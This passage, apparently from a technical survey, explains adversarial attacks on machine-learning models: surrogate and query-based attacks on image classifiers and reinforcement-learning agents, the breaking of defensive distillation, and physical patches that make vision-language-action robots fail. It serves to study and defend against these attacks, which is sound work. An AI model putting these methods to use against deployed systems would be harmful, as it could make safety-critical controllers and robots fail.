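The first real target was MetaMind, an online service that trained neural networks on data its users uploaded. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. After 36 hours the service gave them access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. It returned only labels, and the researchers could not find out its architecture or how it had learned. They describe this as the first properly blinded experiment on adversarial examples as a security risk.

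The researchers trained two surrogates. One began with 150 images from the MNIST test set, which the target had not seen in training. The other began with 100 digits that they wrote on a laptop trackpad, ten of each digit, to check that the attack did not rely on similarities between the MNIST training and test images. The 100 drawings grew to 6,400 labelled samples after six doublings.

Neither surrogate classified digits well. The first was 81.20% accurate and the second 67.00%. The researchers then used FGSM on each surrogate to perturb 10,000 test images with ε = 0.3, and submitted the results to MetaMind. The target misclassified 84.24% of the images made with the first surrogate and 78.72% of those made with the second. These rates count every wrong answer, so they presumably include the 5% or so of images that the target would have misclassified anyway. As ε grew, the target classified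 more and more of the images as 4s or 8s. At ε = 0.25, it classified 89% of the 3s as 8s.

The researchers repeated the attack on classifiers that Amazon and Google had trained automatically on the same digits, each about 92% accurate. Amazon's service also returned probabilities, but the researchers discarded them and used only the labels. They tried a neural network as the surrogate, and also logistic regression, a much simpler model that computes one weighted sum per class. The table shows the percentage of adversarial images that each target misclassified at ε = 0.3. The middle row uses both refinements (the alternating sign and the random selection of inputs).

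| Queries to train the surrogate | Amazon, neural network surrogate | Amazon, logistic regression surrogate | Google, neural network surrogate | Google, logistic regression surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44 | 96.19 | 84.50 | 88.94 |
| 2,000, with refinements | 95.68 | 95.83 | 91.57 | 97.72 |
| 6,400 | 96.78 | 96.43 | 97.17 | 92.05 |

The researchers learned from Amazon's documentation that its model was itself a logistic regression, which helps explain why the simplest surrogate did so well with so few queries. They could not find out what model Google used, but the attack worked there too.

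These success rates depend on a large ε. A change of 0.3 is about 77 grey levels, 300 times the perturbation that halved many Atari scores. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tested a strong white-box attack on the same kind of digits. On average, it could turn an image into a randomly chosen wrong digit without changing any pixel by more than 0.16. Their network was different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the attack on MetaMind used about twice the change that an attacker with the gradient would have needed.

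A person can still read the digits at ε = 0.3, because MNIST images are nearly black and white. The perturbation can't make a black pixel brighter than 0.3 or a white one darker than 0.7. Smaller perturbations were much less effective. Against a digit classifier that Papernot and colleagues had trained themselves, transferred images succeeded 22.35% of the time at ε = 0.25 and 85.22% at ε = 0.5.

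### How good the surrogate has to be

A surrogate with 67% accuracy did nearly as well against MetaMind as one with 81%. Papernot and colleagues saw something similar when they attacked a traffic-sign classifier they had trained themselves to recognize 43 kinds of sign. Two surrogates that began with 1,000 images reached 71.42% accuracy, and a third that began with 500 reached 60.12%. All three fooled the target 64% to 69% of the time at ε = 0.3, and the least accurate did at least as well as the others. They concluded that a surrogate's accuracy does not correlate strongly with how well its adversarial examples transfer.

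Their results on digits are less clear-cut. They trained surrogates with nine different architectures against the same target and attacked it with ε = 0.4. The correlation between a surrogate's accuracy and its transfer rate works out at about 0.88, mostly because of the surrogates at the extremes. The one that copied the target's architecture was the most accurate (82.81%) and transferred best (75.74%), while the three without convolutional layers were the least accurate (69% to 71%) and transferred worst (43% to 54%). The other five had accuracies from 75% to 79% and transfer rates from 61% to 66%, with no clear relation between the two. It seems to matter that the surrogate processes images roughly as the target does. Beyond that, extra accuracy on ordinary images helps an attacker little.

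The attack can run against a target that has no gradient, because only the surrogate has to be smooth. Papernot and colleagues also trained surrogates on the labels of a decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no tests, so its output changes only in jumps. After nine rounds, the basic neural network surrogate matched the tree on only 62.75% of test images, compared with 78% to 82% for the four other kinds of target.

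### Defensive distillation and the vanishing gradient

A service that hides its probabilities masks the gradient on purpose, but training can also mask it by accident. Defensive distillation is the best-known case. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), by Papernot and several of the same colleagues, proposed the method to make classifiers more robust.

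The method alters the softmax that turns a network's raw scores, or logits, into probabilities. With logits z₁, …, z_N and a temperature T, the probability of class i becomes

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(z_N/T)).

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and uses it to label the training images with probabilities instead of single classes. For a badly written 7, these might be 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". The defender then trains a second network with the same architecture to reproduce these probabilities at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 before deploying it.

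Training on probabilities was meant to teach the network which classes resemble each other and so make its output vary more smoothly. In the first tests, distillation at a temperature of 100 cut the success rate of one attack on MNIST from 95.89% to 0.45%. The attack changes a few pixels by a large amount to produce a chosen wrong label. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, its success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. The network's accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

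The gradient had also almost disappeared for most test images. Distillation raised the number of CIFAR-10 test images with an average gradient smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ from 8 to 7,908, out of 10,000. The paper presented this as evidence that the network had become less sensitive to its input.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found a less reassuring cause. During training the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. The division is removed when the network is used, but the logits remain large. They measured an average total logit size of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

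In the earlier case with two possible outputs, the gradient of the loss was p₂(∇z₂ − ∇z₁), where p₂ is the probability of the less likely output. If the first logit leads by 5, p₂ is about 0.007. Distillation might turn that lead into 500, which makes p₂ about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds p₂ to zero, which makes the gradient zero too. The difference ∇z₂ − ∇z₁, which shows how to make the second output overtake the first, is still inside the network.

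Papernot and colleagues used a surrogate to attack their own defence, defensive distillation. They trained distilled digit classifiers at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when they ran it directly on these networks, as *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) had reported. FGSM images made on a surrogate fooled the distilled networks at every temperature. They had trained the surrogate in the ordinary way on the distilled network's labels, so its logits were of ordinary size and its gradient was intact.

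Carlini and Wagner showed that an attacker with the weights doesn't need a surrogate either. They took the few-pixel attack that distillation had stopped, divided the logits by T before the softmax to restore the gradient, and made two other small changes. The attack then produced the chosen wrong digit for 96.4% of images while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded 86% of the time and had to change more pixels, though they note that they had adapted it to distilled networks.

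Their later and stronger attack avoids the softmax altogether. To make the network choose class t, it searches for a small perturbation that also lowers

f(x′) = max(max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ),

where Z(x′) stands for the logits of the perturbed image. The first term is the amount by which class t trails its closest rival. It goes on changing smoothly however large the logits are. The constant κ sets how far ahead class t must be before the search stops gaining from it.

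Carlini and Wagner ran this attack on distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, measuring perturbations in three ways, and it succeeded on every image. The perturbations were somewhat larger than on ordinary networks. The largest change to any pixel, averaged over images, rose from 0.16 to 0.18 on MNIST and from 0.013 to 0.023 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase is sizeable in relative terms, but 0.023 is still only about six grey levels.

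They also repeated the original test of temperature. With the older attack, the success rate fell steeply as the temperature rose, as the 2015 paper had found. With the new attack, the correlation between temperature and the average size of the perturbation was −0.05. A higher temperature had made the older attack fail more often without increasing the size of the perturbation needed to cause an error. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, describe distillation as the best defence of its day and note that it lasted less than a year.

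Rounding does not explain every failed attack, because plain FGSM still failed against distilled networks after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T. They could not explain why. A successful attack doesn't have to be elaborate, though, since *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports getting past distillation with much simpler ones.

### Adversarial training at two strengths

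The distillation results suggest a test for gradient masking. An attacker with the target's own gradient should do at least as well as one working from a copy. If the copy gives the better attack, the target's gradient is probably misleading. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) applied this test to a revised version of the defence that addressed its numerical problems. Attacks from a copy with the same architecture and training data were about as successful as direct ones, which the paper took as a sign that the new version was less likely to rely on masking.

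Papernot and colleagues had already made the same comparison for adversarial training, or training a model on inputs perturbed to fool it. They trained digit classifiers alternately on ordinary images and FGSM images, with ε = 0.15 for some classifiers and 0.3 for others. They then attacked each classifier with FGSM, first using its own gradient and then a surrogate's.

| ε in training | ε in the attack | Success with the target's gradient | Success with a surrogate's gradient |
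|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

Training at ε = 0.15 produced the pattern that suggests masking. The surrogate attack was nearly four times as successful as the direct one at ε = 0.3, so most of the apparent protection came from the gradient being a poor guide. After training at ε = 0.3, however, neither attack achieved much at that size, and the direct attack was stronger at ε = 0.4, as it should be if the gradient is reliable.

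Papernot and colleagues concluded that a model made robust only to very small changes is masking its gradient, while training on larger ones can stop the surrogate attack. In a post for OpenAI, Papernot, Goodfellow and others are more critical of adversarial training. They group it with distillation and suggest that both flatten the model more than they correct its answers. The first two rows of the table support that view, but the last two do not. However, every attack in the table is a single FGSM step, so the low rates for the more strongly trained model don't rule out errors that a better search would find. Later work addresses this question with stronger attacks.

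How a defender carries out adversarial training also matters. Google's service did not let the researchers add adversarial images at every step, so they added large batches at long intervals. The resulting model misclassified 8.75% of ordinary digits, and their surrogate attack fooled it every time.

Neither defence was designed to hide the gradient, so a defender can't rule out masking just because nobody intended it. Label smoothing, for example, replaces "certainly a 7" in the training data with "almost certainly a 7". *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) describes it as a simpler relative of distillation that helps against FGSM but not against more careful attacks, and *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) traces masking in more recent defences to label smoothing. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and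 proposes ways to measure it without designing an attack for each model.

### Errors that remain and costs that rise

The thought experiment shows that hiding a classifier's probabilities removes none of its errors. This strictly applies only when the defender changes what the model reports and leaves the model itself unchanged. Distillation and adversarial training produce new weights and therefore a different set of errors, and researchers have to measure whether that set is smaller.

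Whether an attacker can find the remaining errors also has to be tested. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* claims that an attacker can use transfer to evade any defence that hides the gradient but leaves the wrong predictions in place. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that transfer often works against such defences. Much of that evidence comes from MNIST, where *Extending Defensive Distillation* notes that adversarial examples transfer unusually well between architectures. Transfer rates were lower on traffic signs, and FGSM images made with a surrogate had little effect on some Pong agents. If transfer fails, the errors remain, but the attacker needs another way to find them.

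Masking can also make an attack more work. The attacker on MetaMind had to send thousands of queries before making a single adversarial image, and a service can limit queries or watch for unusual ones. Papernot and colleagues reply that several users could share the querying to avoid notice. They also found that larger inputs and more complex models required more queries. Hiding probabilities stops some attacks, such as an earlier evolutionary search against malware detectors, which used the detector's scores to choose which variants to keep.

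According to *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, attackers who rely on transfer also find it harder to choose which wrong label the target will give, and they may have to make their own model misclassify the input by a larger margin. Carlini and Wagner measured that margin with the constant κ. Images made on one ordinary digit classifier fooled another almost every time once κ reached 20. Against a distilled classifier, κ had to reach 40.

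## Agents copied by watching or querying them

Attackers of the models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google had to choose images and submit them to get labels. An attacker who watches an agent can avoid some of this work, because the agent produces a new pair of observation and action at every step, and each pair is a labelled example for training a surrogate. The observations also arrive in order, so they show how the environment responds to the agent. In some systems the attacker can see the reward too.

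An attacker who only watches an agent can't choose which situations to learn about, because the agent visits only those its own play leads to. The attacker may also be unable to run the environment. Researchers have tested how well attackers do with less and less of this information.

### A copy that learns alongside its target

Huang and colleagues misled trained agents frame by frame, without changing their weights. *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) instead describes an attack on a DQN agent during training, intended to make it learn the wrong policy. The attacker sees every observation, action and reward, and knows the reward function and roughly how often the agent updates part of its network, but does not know the architecture or the weights. The attacker can slightly change any pixel but cannot change the score.

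The attack exploits a detail of DQN training. The algorithm keeps two networks. It adjusts the first, Q, at every step and uses it to choose actions. The second, Q̂, is an older copy of Q that the algorithm refreshes every c steps. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and then sees state s′. Training moves Q(s, a) towards

y = r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the possible next actions a′, and γ (0.99 here) discounts later reward. If an attacker alters s′ before the agent sees it, the agent may choose a worse next action, and it also learns from a corrupted value of y. The altered frame then goes into the agent's memory, where training can draw on it again.

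Before the target starts learning, the attacker trains a DQN agent on the same game with the score reversed, so that it learns to lose. They also set up a surrogate of the target with random weights. At every step of the target's training, the attacker then does the following:

1. Observe the state, the target's action, the reward and the next state s′.
2. Find the action that the losing agent would take in s′.
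3. Use the surrogate's gradient to perturb s′ so that the surrogate prefers that action.
4. Train the surrogate on this step, using the perturbed s′ and the DQN rule.
5. Show the perturbed s′ to the target.
6. Every c steps, refresh the surrogate's own copy of Q̂.

The surrogate learns from the same experience as the target, so the attacker doesn't have to query the target. Training the losing agent does require the game, so this attacker has a good deal of access.

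Behzadan and Munir tested the parts of the attack on a version of Pong with three actions. Without an attack, their DQN agent took about 16 hours to reach a 51% win rate against a simple scripted opponent. They first perturbed 100 observations at each of several stages of training, trying to make the agent's own network choose a different, randomly picked action. The Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA), the few-pixel attack that defensive distillation had briefly stopped, succeeded every time. FGSM with a fixed ε became less successful as training went on, by about one per cent for every 100,000 observations.

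They then tried the same perturbations on a second network, and more than 70% also affected it. This test favoured the attacker because the second network had a similar architecture and had learned from the same memory of play, whereas Huang and colleagues' agents had each gathered their own experience.

In the full attack, the target's reward soon fell below that of an unattacked agent, and the target kept losing for the rest of the experiment. But the researchers measured reward while the perturbations continued, so their result can't separate the loss caused by a badly learned policy from the loss caused by perturbed frames misleading the agent during measurement. Testing the agent on clean frames afterwards would have separated the two.

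### Asking for the action values

Some attackers can submit observations to a trained agent and read its Q-values. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) develops two ways to use these values.

The first is imitation. The attacker collects observations and the target's Q-values for each one, converts the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, and trains a surrogate to reproduce those probabilities. The attacker then runs FGSM on the surrogate. This resembles the attack on MetaMind, but each answer reveals more than a label would because it also shows how close the other actions came to being chosen.

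The second method estimates the target's gradient directly, without a surrogate. To find how the loss L depends on one pixel sᵢ, the attacker submits the observation twice, once with that pixel raised by a small amount δ and once with it lowered by δ. The finite-difference estimate of the slope is

∂L/∂sᵢ ≈ (L(s + δeᵢ) − L(s − δeᵢ)) / 2δ,

where eᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i. If the two losses are 0.6004 and 0.5996 and δ is 0.01, the slope is 0.0008 / 0.02 = 0.04. Taking one point on each side cancels the effect of the curve's bend, so the error shrinks in proportion to δ².

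This only works if the target returns numbers that change smoothly, so returning just the chosen action does stop this particular attack.

The method also needs many queries. Xiao and colleagues counted 14,112 for an 84×84 image, at two per pixel. An Atari agent's full observation has four such images, so a complete gradient takes 56,448 queries. At 1,000 queries per second, that is almost a minute for a single observation, and the game will have moved past that observation before the gradient is ready.

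They reduced the number of queries by sampling. In image networks, the large entries of the gradient tend to lie close together. The attacker estimates the slope at some randomly chosen pixels, keeps those where its size is at least θ, and then queries their neighbours. Repeating this finds the regions where the gradient is large. On a driving simulator, 10 rounds took about 1,200 queries per image and 100 rounds took about 6,000. The resulting attacks were about as strong as those using the full 14,112 queries.

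Xiao and colleagues also worked out when this beats choosing pixels at random. If 10% of all pixels have slopes above the threshold, following neighbours is more efficient as long as more than 10% of the neighbours of a pixel just above the threshold are also above it. The attacker loses some accuracy, because each pixel they skip can add an error of up to θ to the estimated gradient.

Even 1,200 queries per frame is too slow for a live attack, so the researchers also averaged the estimated gradients over some early frames and applied the resulting perturbation to every later frame. Using the 20% of early frames in which the Q-values varied most between actions worked better than using the 20% in which they varied least. With 60 early frames, that means estimating gradients for 12, which would take about 15,000 to 72,000 queries for the whole episode. On Pong, the first 10 frames were enough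 for a strong attack, but on Enduro, a racing game, 160 frames worked better than 10 or 60.

On the driving simulator, perturbations made this way from finite differences did nearly as much damage as those from the real gradient, while random perturbations had little effect. Attacks using imitation or finite differences lowered the agent's reward more than FGSM on a surrogate trained separately in the same simulator. This held for imitation whether or not the surrogate had the target's architecture. So an attacker who can query the agent may do better than one who has the whole training environment but never queries it.

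### Eavesdropping on a trained agent

Some attackers can neither query the agent nor run its environment. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a vehicle that sends its camera images over a wireless network to a server, which sends back driving commands. An attacker who has broken into the image channel can read and alter the images, but the commands may travel over a separate, encrypted channel. The attacker also may not know what the vehicle is rewarded for.

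The researchers trained a different surrogate for each level of access.

| The attacker sees | Surrogate | What it learns to predict from the current frames |
|---|---|---|
| Observations only | Psychic | The next frame |
| Observations and rewards | Assessor | The total discounted reward still to come |
| Observations and actions | Imitator | The target's action |

A psychic can help attack an agent even though it doesn't output actions, because predicting the next frame requires predicting what the agent will do. In Breakout, the agent moves a paddle at the bottom of the screen, so a model that predicts where the paddle will be has implicitly learned something about the policy. The assessor helps for a similar reason, since the things on screen that affect future reward are mostly things the agent has to respond to.

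To run FGSM on the imitator, the attacker treats the imitator's predicted action as the correct answer, as Huang and colleagues did with the agent's preferred action. The psychic and the assessor predict numbers, so treating their exact predictions as correct would make the loss and its gradient zero. Inkawhich and colleagues instead used the prediction plus a small constant as the correct answer. For the assessor, raising the loss then means lowering the predicted reward, so the perturbation makes the situation look worse than it is.

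They attacked DQN and PPO agents on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. They first found that small random noise alone severely damaged the scores of ordinary agents, although Kos and Song had found their A3C agent on Pong less sensitive to small amounts of noise. Atari frames normally contain no noise, so an agent can become dependent on exact pixel values. This sensitivity was a problem for the experiment because even a surrogate with a useless gradient would produce noise that lowered the target's score. The researchers therefore trained all their targets with random noise added to the frames, so that if a perturbation still hurt an agent, its direction had to matter.

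The benchmark was a surrogate agent trained in the target's real environment with the same algorithm and architecture. The imitators did about as well on all four games, against both DQN and PPO. Assessors generally needed a larger ε to do the same damage. Psychics were weaker still, except on Breakout, where they roughly matched the others. The researchers attribute the exception to how Breakout works: the next frame depends only on the current one and the agent's move. Pong has an opponent and Seaquest has fish, so much of what a psychic learns there has nothing to do with the agent.

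The imitators succeeded even though they had a different architecture from the target and had never played the game. The benchmark surrogate learned from its own play, starting from its own random weights, so it may have found a different good way to play. The imitator learned the target's decisions in the situations the target actually meets. Inkawhich and colleagues also mapped which parts of the screen influenced each model, and the imitator's map tended to look most like the target's. Imitation also beat separately trained surrogates in the driving experiments of Xiao and colleagues, which fits this explanation.

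An attacker who sees both actions and rewards can also choose when to attack. They train a psychic that takes the action as an extra input, and use it to predict the frame that would follow each possible action. The assessor then estimates the value of each predicted frame, and the attacker acts when these values vary widely, as in Lin and colleagues' rule. This worked clearly better than attacking at random moments, but worse than applying the original rule to a surrogate trained in the real environment.

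The attacker needs a lot of recordings to do this. The researchers trained each model on roughly 5.3 million observed steps, using a store of 100,000 observations that they refilled about 53 times. The total and the refill count assume that each of their 2.5 million training iterations used one batch of 64.

### Twenty recorded episodes

Fan and colleagues needed far fewer, with 20 recordings totaling 6,000 steps on each of their four main simulated tasks. They attacked safe reinforcement learning controllers, which learn to earn reward while keeping a separate measure of cost below a limit. In one task, a simulated car drives in a circle and incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a boundary. The attacker wants to raise this cost but doesn't know how the designers defined it.

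The attacker builds three models. The first, ĉ, scores how unlike the recordings an observation looks. To train it, the attacker runs a learning agent in a matching environment and fits ĉ to give −1 for observations from the recordings and +1 for observations from the learner. The second model, π, is the learner's policy. The learner receives the ordinary task reward but is penalized for states that ĉ scores highly, so it gradually behaves more like the recorded controller. After two rounds, the attacker keeps π as a surrogate of the target. The third model, f, learns from the recordings to predict the next observation from the current one and an action.

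During the attack, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ, within the limit ε, that makes the following as large as possible:

ĉ(f(oₜ, π(oₜ + δ))).

The surrogate π maps the perturbed observation to an action, f predicts the result of that action, and ĉ scores the result. The perturbation goes only into π because the attack doesn't alter the world. All three models are smooth, so backpropagation gives the gradient of the whole expression. The attacker takes 25 PGD steps and passes the final perturbed observation to the real controller.

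The table shows the average cost per episode at ε = 0.10. The fourth column uses the same objective with the target's own gradient in place of the surrogate's, so comparing it with the last column shows how much the attacker lost by not having that gradient. (The last column averages 50 episodes and the others 20.)

| Task | No attack | Random noise | Target's gradient | Surrogate's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
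| Car driving in a circle | 0.7 | 39.1 | 100.7 | 96.8 |
| Car driving along a corridor | 0.1 | 34.0 | 70.2 | 58.5 |
| Drone flying in a circle | 0.0 | 11.7 | 68.8 | 43.2 |
| Drone flying along a corridor | 0.0 | 128.8 | 267.1 | 65.6 |

On the two car tasks, attacking with the surrogate's gradient worked almost as well as attacking with the target's. On the last task, the surrogate attack failed, doing worse than random noise. The same objective raised the cost to 267.1 with the target's gradient, so the surrogate must have caused the failure. At ε = 0.20, the surrogate attack reached a cost of 256.1 on this task.

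Fan and colleagues also tested a driving simulator, MetaDrive, where the cost is the number of steps above a speed limit. The attack raised the cost from 0.01 to 11.93 per episode, while the reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7, so someone monitoring the reward would hardly have noticed. Across all five tasks, each tested at three values of ε, the attack did more harm than random noise in 12 of 15 cases.

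ĉ never learns what the designers consider unsafe, only how the recorded controller's observations differ from the learner's. To check that this difference mattered, the researchers trained ĉ with shuffled labels and kept everything else the same. With the target's gradient, the average cost on the first task fell from 100.7 to 52.8, not far above random noise.

An attacker can use recordings of a controller other than the target. The researchers trained the attacker's models on recordings of one controller and attacked another that had learned the same task independently. Across 33 combinations of controllers and ε, the median ratio of the resulting cost to the cost achieved with the target's own recordings was 1.03. Keeping a controller's behaviour private may therefore help little if someone else publishes recordings of a similar one.

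They also ran the attack on a small wheeled robot driving around an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs, compared with none of 20 without an attack and none of 5 with random noise. The same attack succeeded in all 5 runs when it used the target's own gradient. An encoder compressed each camera image to 128 numbers, and the attacker changed those numbers and the measured speed and turning rate, but not the image itself. This would require access to the robot's software.

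### A patch made on a public robot model

Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction such as "pick up the blue cube" and output movements. They learn mostly by imitating large collections of demonstrations rather than from rewards, but they still map observations to actions. Some of the best-known have public weights, so an attacker can use one of these as the surrogate without watching the target.

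In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenVLA, a public model. They designed a patch covering 5% of the camera image. Unlike the perturbations on Atari, a patch is easy to see, but an attacker could in principle print one and leave it in the robot's view. The same patch has to work for every task and every frame.

Earlier patches maximised the error in the surrogate's movements. But models encode movements in very different ways. OpenVLA picks them from a fixed vocabulary, UniVLA uses a learned code, and CronusVLA outputs continuous numbers and takes several frames as input. Fu and colleagues suspected that the earlier patches exploited peculiarities of the surrogate's output, so they attacked the features instead, the internal numbers a network computes from an image.

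Their patch is designed to change the features in the regions the model attends to most, which tend to include the robot's own arm, and to have features that resemble those of a robot arm. To create this resemblance, they alternate between comparing the patch's features with words such as "claw" and with the features of the real arm. If the patch works, the model mistakes it for the robot's arm and plans movements from the wrong place.

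They made the patch on one version of OpenVLA and tested it on that model and 11 others in LIBERO, a simulator of tabletop tasks, with 500 attempts per model. The patch caused every attempt to fail on the model used to make it. The table gives the average percentage of failed attempts on the other models, for this patch and for the best of the earlier ones.

| Target | No patch | Earlier patch | VLA-Hijack |
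|---|---|---|---|
| Three other versions of OpenVLA | 28.7 | 96.2 | 99.9 |
| Four versions of UniVLA | 5.1 | 18.4 | 73.6 |
| Four versions of CronusVLA | 8.3 | 12.7 | 21.1 |

The average over all 11 is 61.64%, but the attack transfers unevenly. The OpenVLA versions are closely related to the surrogate, and the earlier patch also worked on them. The new method made the largest difference on UniVLA, though one of the four UniVLA versions still failed only 25.2% of the time. CronusVLA was mostly unaffected.

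In a harder test, the researchers made the patch from photographs of real robots and then tried it in the simulator. The average failure rate across 12 models was 63.68%. With the earlier patches, the rate was between 18% and 21%, slightly above the 16% for a patch of random noise and below the 23% for a pasted picture of a robot arm.

### Why perturbations carry over

Some geometry explains why a rough surrogate can be good enough. Let u be the surrogate's input gradient and v the target's. In the ℓ2 version of the attack, the attacker moves the input a distance r in the direction of u. By the linear approximation, the target's loss rises by

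r (u · v) / ‖u‖ = r ‖v‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. With v itself the attacker would achieve r‖v‖, so the surrogate delivers a fraction cos θ of the greatest possible effect. If cos θ is 0.2, the attacker can make up for it with a perturbation five times as large.

The length of u cancels out, so the surrogate's output matters only through its effect on the direction of u. Inkawhich and colleagues proposed this as the reason perturbations computed from a psychic can fool an agent. The two models can produce different kinds of output, as long as they have learned related tasks and their input gradients have similar shapes. Their evidence for this similarity is a visual comparison rather than a measurement of the angle between the gradients.

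Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, measured something close to this in robot policies. They fed the same images to a surrogate and a target and tried to predict the target's features from the surrogate's with a single linear map, A. It accounted for about 65% of the variation. They then showed what follows if the rest, the part the map misses, changes by at most e when the patch appears. A patch that shifts the surrogate's features by Δz must shift the target's by at least

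σ‖Δz‖ − e,

where σ is the smallest factor by which A stretches any direction. If σ is 0.5, the surrogate's features move by 10 and e is 2, the target's must move by at least 3. The guarantee is worthless if σ is close to zero, and a shift in features doesn't always make the robot fail. Still, it gives a reason to attack features instead of outputs.

Their patch supports the idea. They made it on OpenVLA and tested it on OpenVLA-oft, which other researchers built from OpenVLA with a different training recipe. It cut the success rate of a version trained on all four groups of LIBERO tasks from 98.25% to 5.75% when the surrogate had also been trained in the simulator, and to 40.25% when the surrogate had been trained on real robots. The attack lost most of its effect when the researchers removed the part that pushes features away from their normal values. On versions of OpenVLA-oft trained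 separately on each group of tasks, the success rate was then 85.75%, compared with 61.5% under the full attack.

The two groups disagree about which features to attack. Both noticed that patches trained on movement errors come to resemble parts of a robot arm. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that every such model relies on seeing its own arm, and they strengthen the resemblance. Lu and colleagues regard it as overfitting to one robot and try to avoid it. Fu and colleagues' results on UniVLA favour their view, because UniVLA differs more from OpenVLA than OpenVLA-oft does. But they didn't test Lu and colleagues' patch, so there is no direct comparison.

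Perturbations can also fit the surrogate too closely. Iterative attacks normally beat single-step ones when the attacker has the target's gradient, but Inkawhich and colleagues found that the iterative attack they tried did worse than one-step FGSM. They suggest that many small steps tailor the perturbation to details of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. Fan and colleagues did well with 25 steps, so this isn't a general rule. The weak results on CronusVLA may have a related cause, since a model that combines several frames could process the patch differently, but Fu and colleagues did not investigate this.

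A surrogate attack can also fail because the target is robust. Fan and colleagues found this with some cars that had learned to drive more slowly along the corridor under a different algorithm. At ε = 0.10 or less, these cars incurred no cost under the surrogate attack, or even when the attacker had their own gradient. They had a real margin of safety, unlike the drone in the corridor, which looked safe only until the attacker used its gradient. However, their reward was lower, between 721 and 794 compared with 853, and at ε = 0.20 the attack still raised their cost to between 29 and 68.

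### Limiting queries, hiding actions and encrypting channels

Limiting queries makes it much harder to estimate gradients by finite differences, and returning only actions prevents it. Neither measure affects an attacker who learns from the agent's ordinary operation. Inkawhich and colleagues built their imitators without querying the agent, and Fan and colleagues built their surrogates the same way. An owner who limits queries but publishes recordings of the agent still allows this easier attack.

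Hiding the actions makes the attack harder. It rules out imitators, and on most of the Atari games the remaining surrogates needed a larger ε. Fan and colleagues would also lose the data for their model f. But physical actions are difficult to hide, because anyone watching a car can see it turn. The psychic's success on Breakout also shows that a sequence of observations can reveal much of what the agent did.

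Encryption that only prevents the attacker from reading actions and rewards has the limited benefits of hiding them. If encryption protects the observations and detects any tampering, it stops an attacker on the network from delivering a perturbation. It cannot stop a printed patch, because the camera records the patch as part of the scene before the data is encrypted.

Hiding the gradient also cannot stop attacks that change the environment. Xiao and colleagues altered a simulated robot's weight distribution, or the friction and bumps of a road, by up to 10%, without tampering with the agent's observations. They searched for changes that would make the agent fail in a particular way, and could make a one-legged hopping robot fall almost exactly as they had chosen.

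Randomness is another possible defence. Behzadan and Munir suggested varying how often a learning agent acts at random, so that an attacker could be less sure it would follow the induced policy, but they did not test this. Random actions also lower the agent's reward when nobody is attacking. A perturbation can still affect an agent that samples its actions, by changing the probability of each one. If it cuts the chance of the right move from 90% to 10%, the agent will usually make a wrong one.

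Adding random noise to observations during training has had mixed results. The Atari agents that Inkawhich and colleagues trained this way remained vulnerable to perturbations from every kind of surrogate. In the robot experiments of Fan and colleagues, noise training lowered the cost under attack at ε = 0.10 from 96.8 to 71.9 for the car driving in a circle, but raised it from 65.6 to 259.2 for the drone in the corridor.

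Fan and colleagues also tried adding noise to the recordings, or mixing in episodes of random behaviour, before the attacker got them. For the drone flying in a circle, this weakened the attack in 14 of 15 cases but also made the recordings much less useful for training a legitimate imitator. For the car driving in a circle, it weakened the attack in some cases and strengthened it in others. For the drone in the corridor at ε = 0.10 or less, it made the attack 2.4 to 25 times as damaging to the target.

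## Image classifiers whose defences broke the gradient

The attackers who built surrogates of agents lacked the agents' weights. A defender can also deny a usable gradient to an attacker who has the weights, by adding a step that backpropagation can't handle. Several groups proposed defences for image classifiers that worked this way, and other researchers soon broke most of them.

### Nine defences from one conference

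In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine of the 13 defence papers from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. They chose the papers that claimed to withstand a white-box attacker but offered no mathematical proof. Their attacker knew the weights and every detail of the defence except the random numbers it would draw. They kept within each paper's perturbation limit, because breaking a defence with a larger perturbation would not have disproved its designers' claim.

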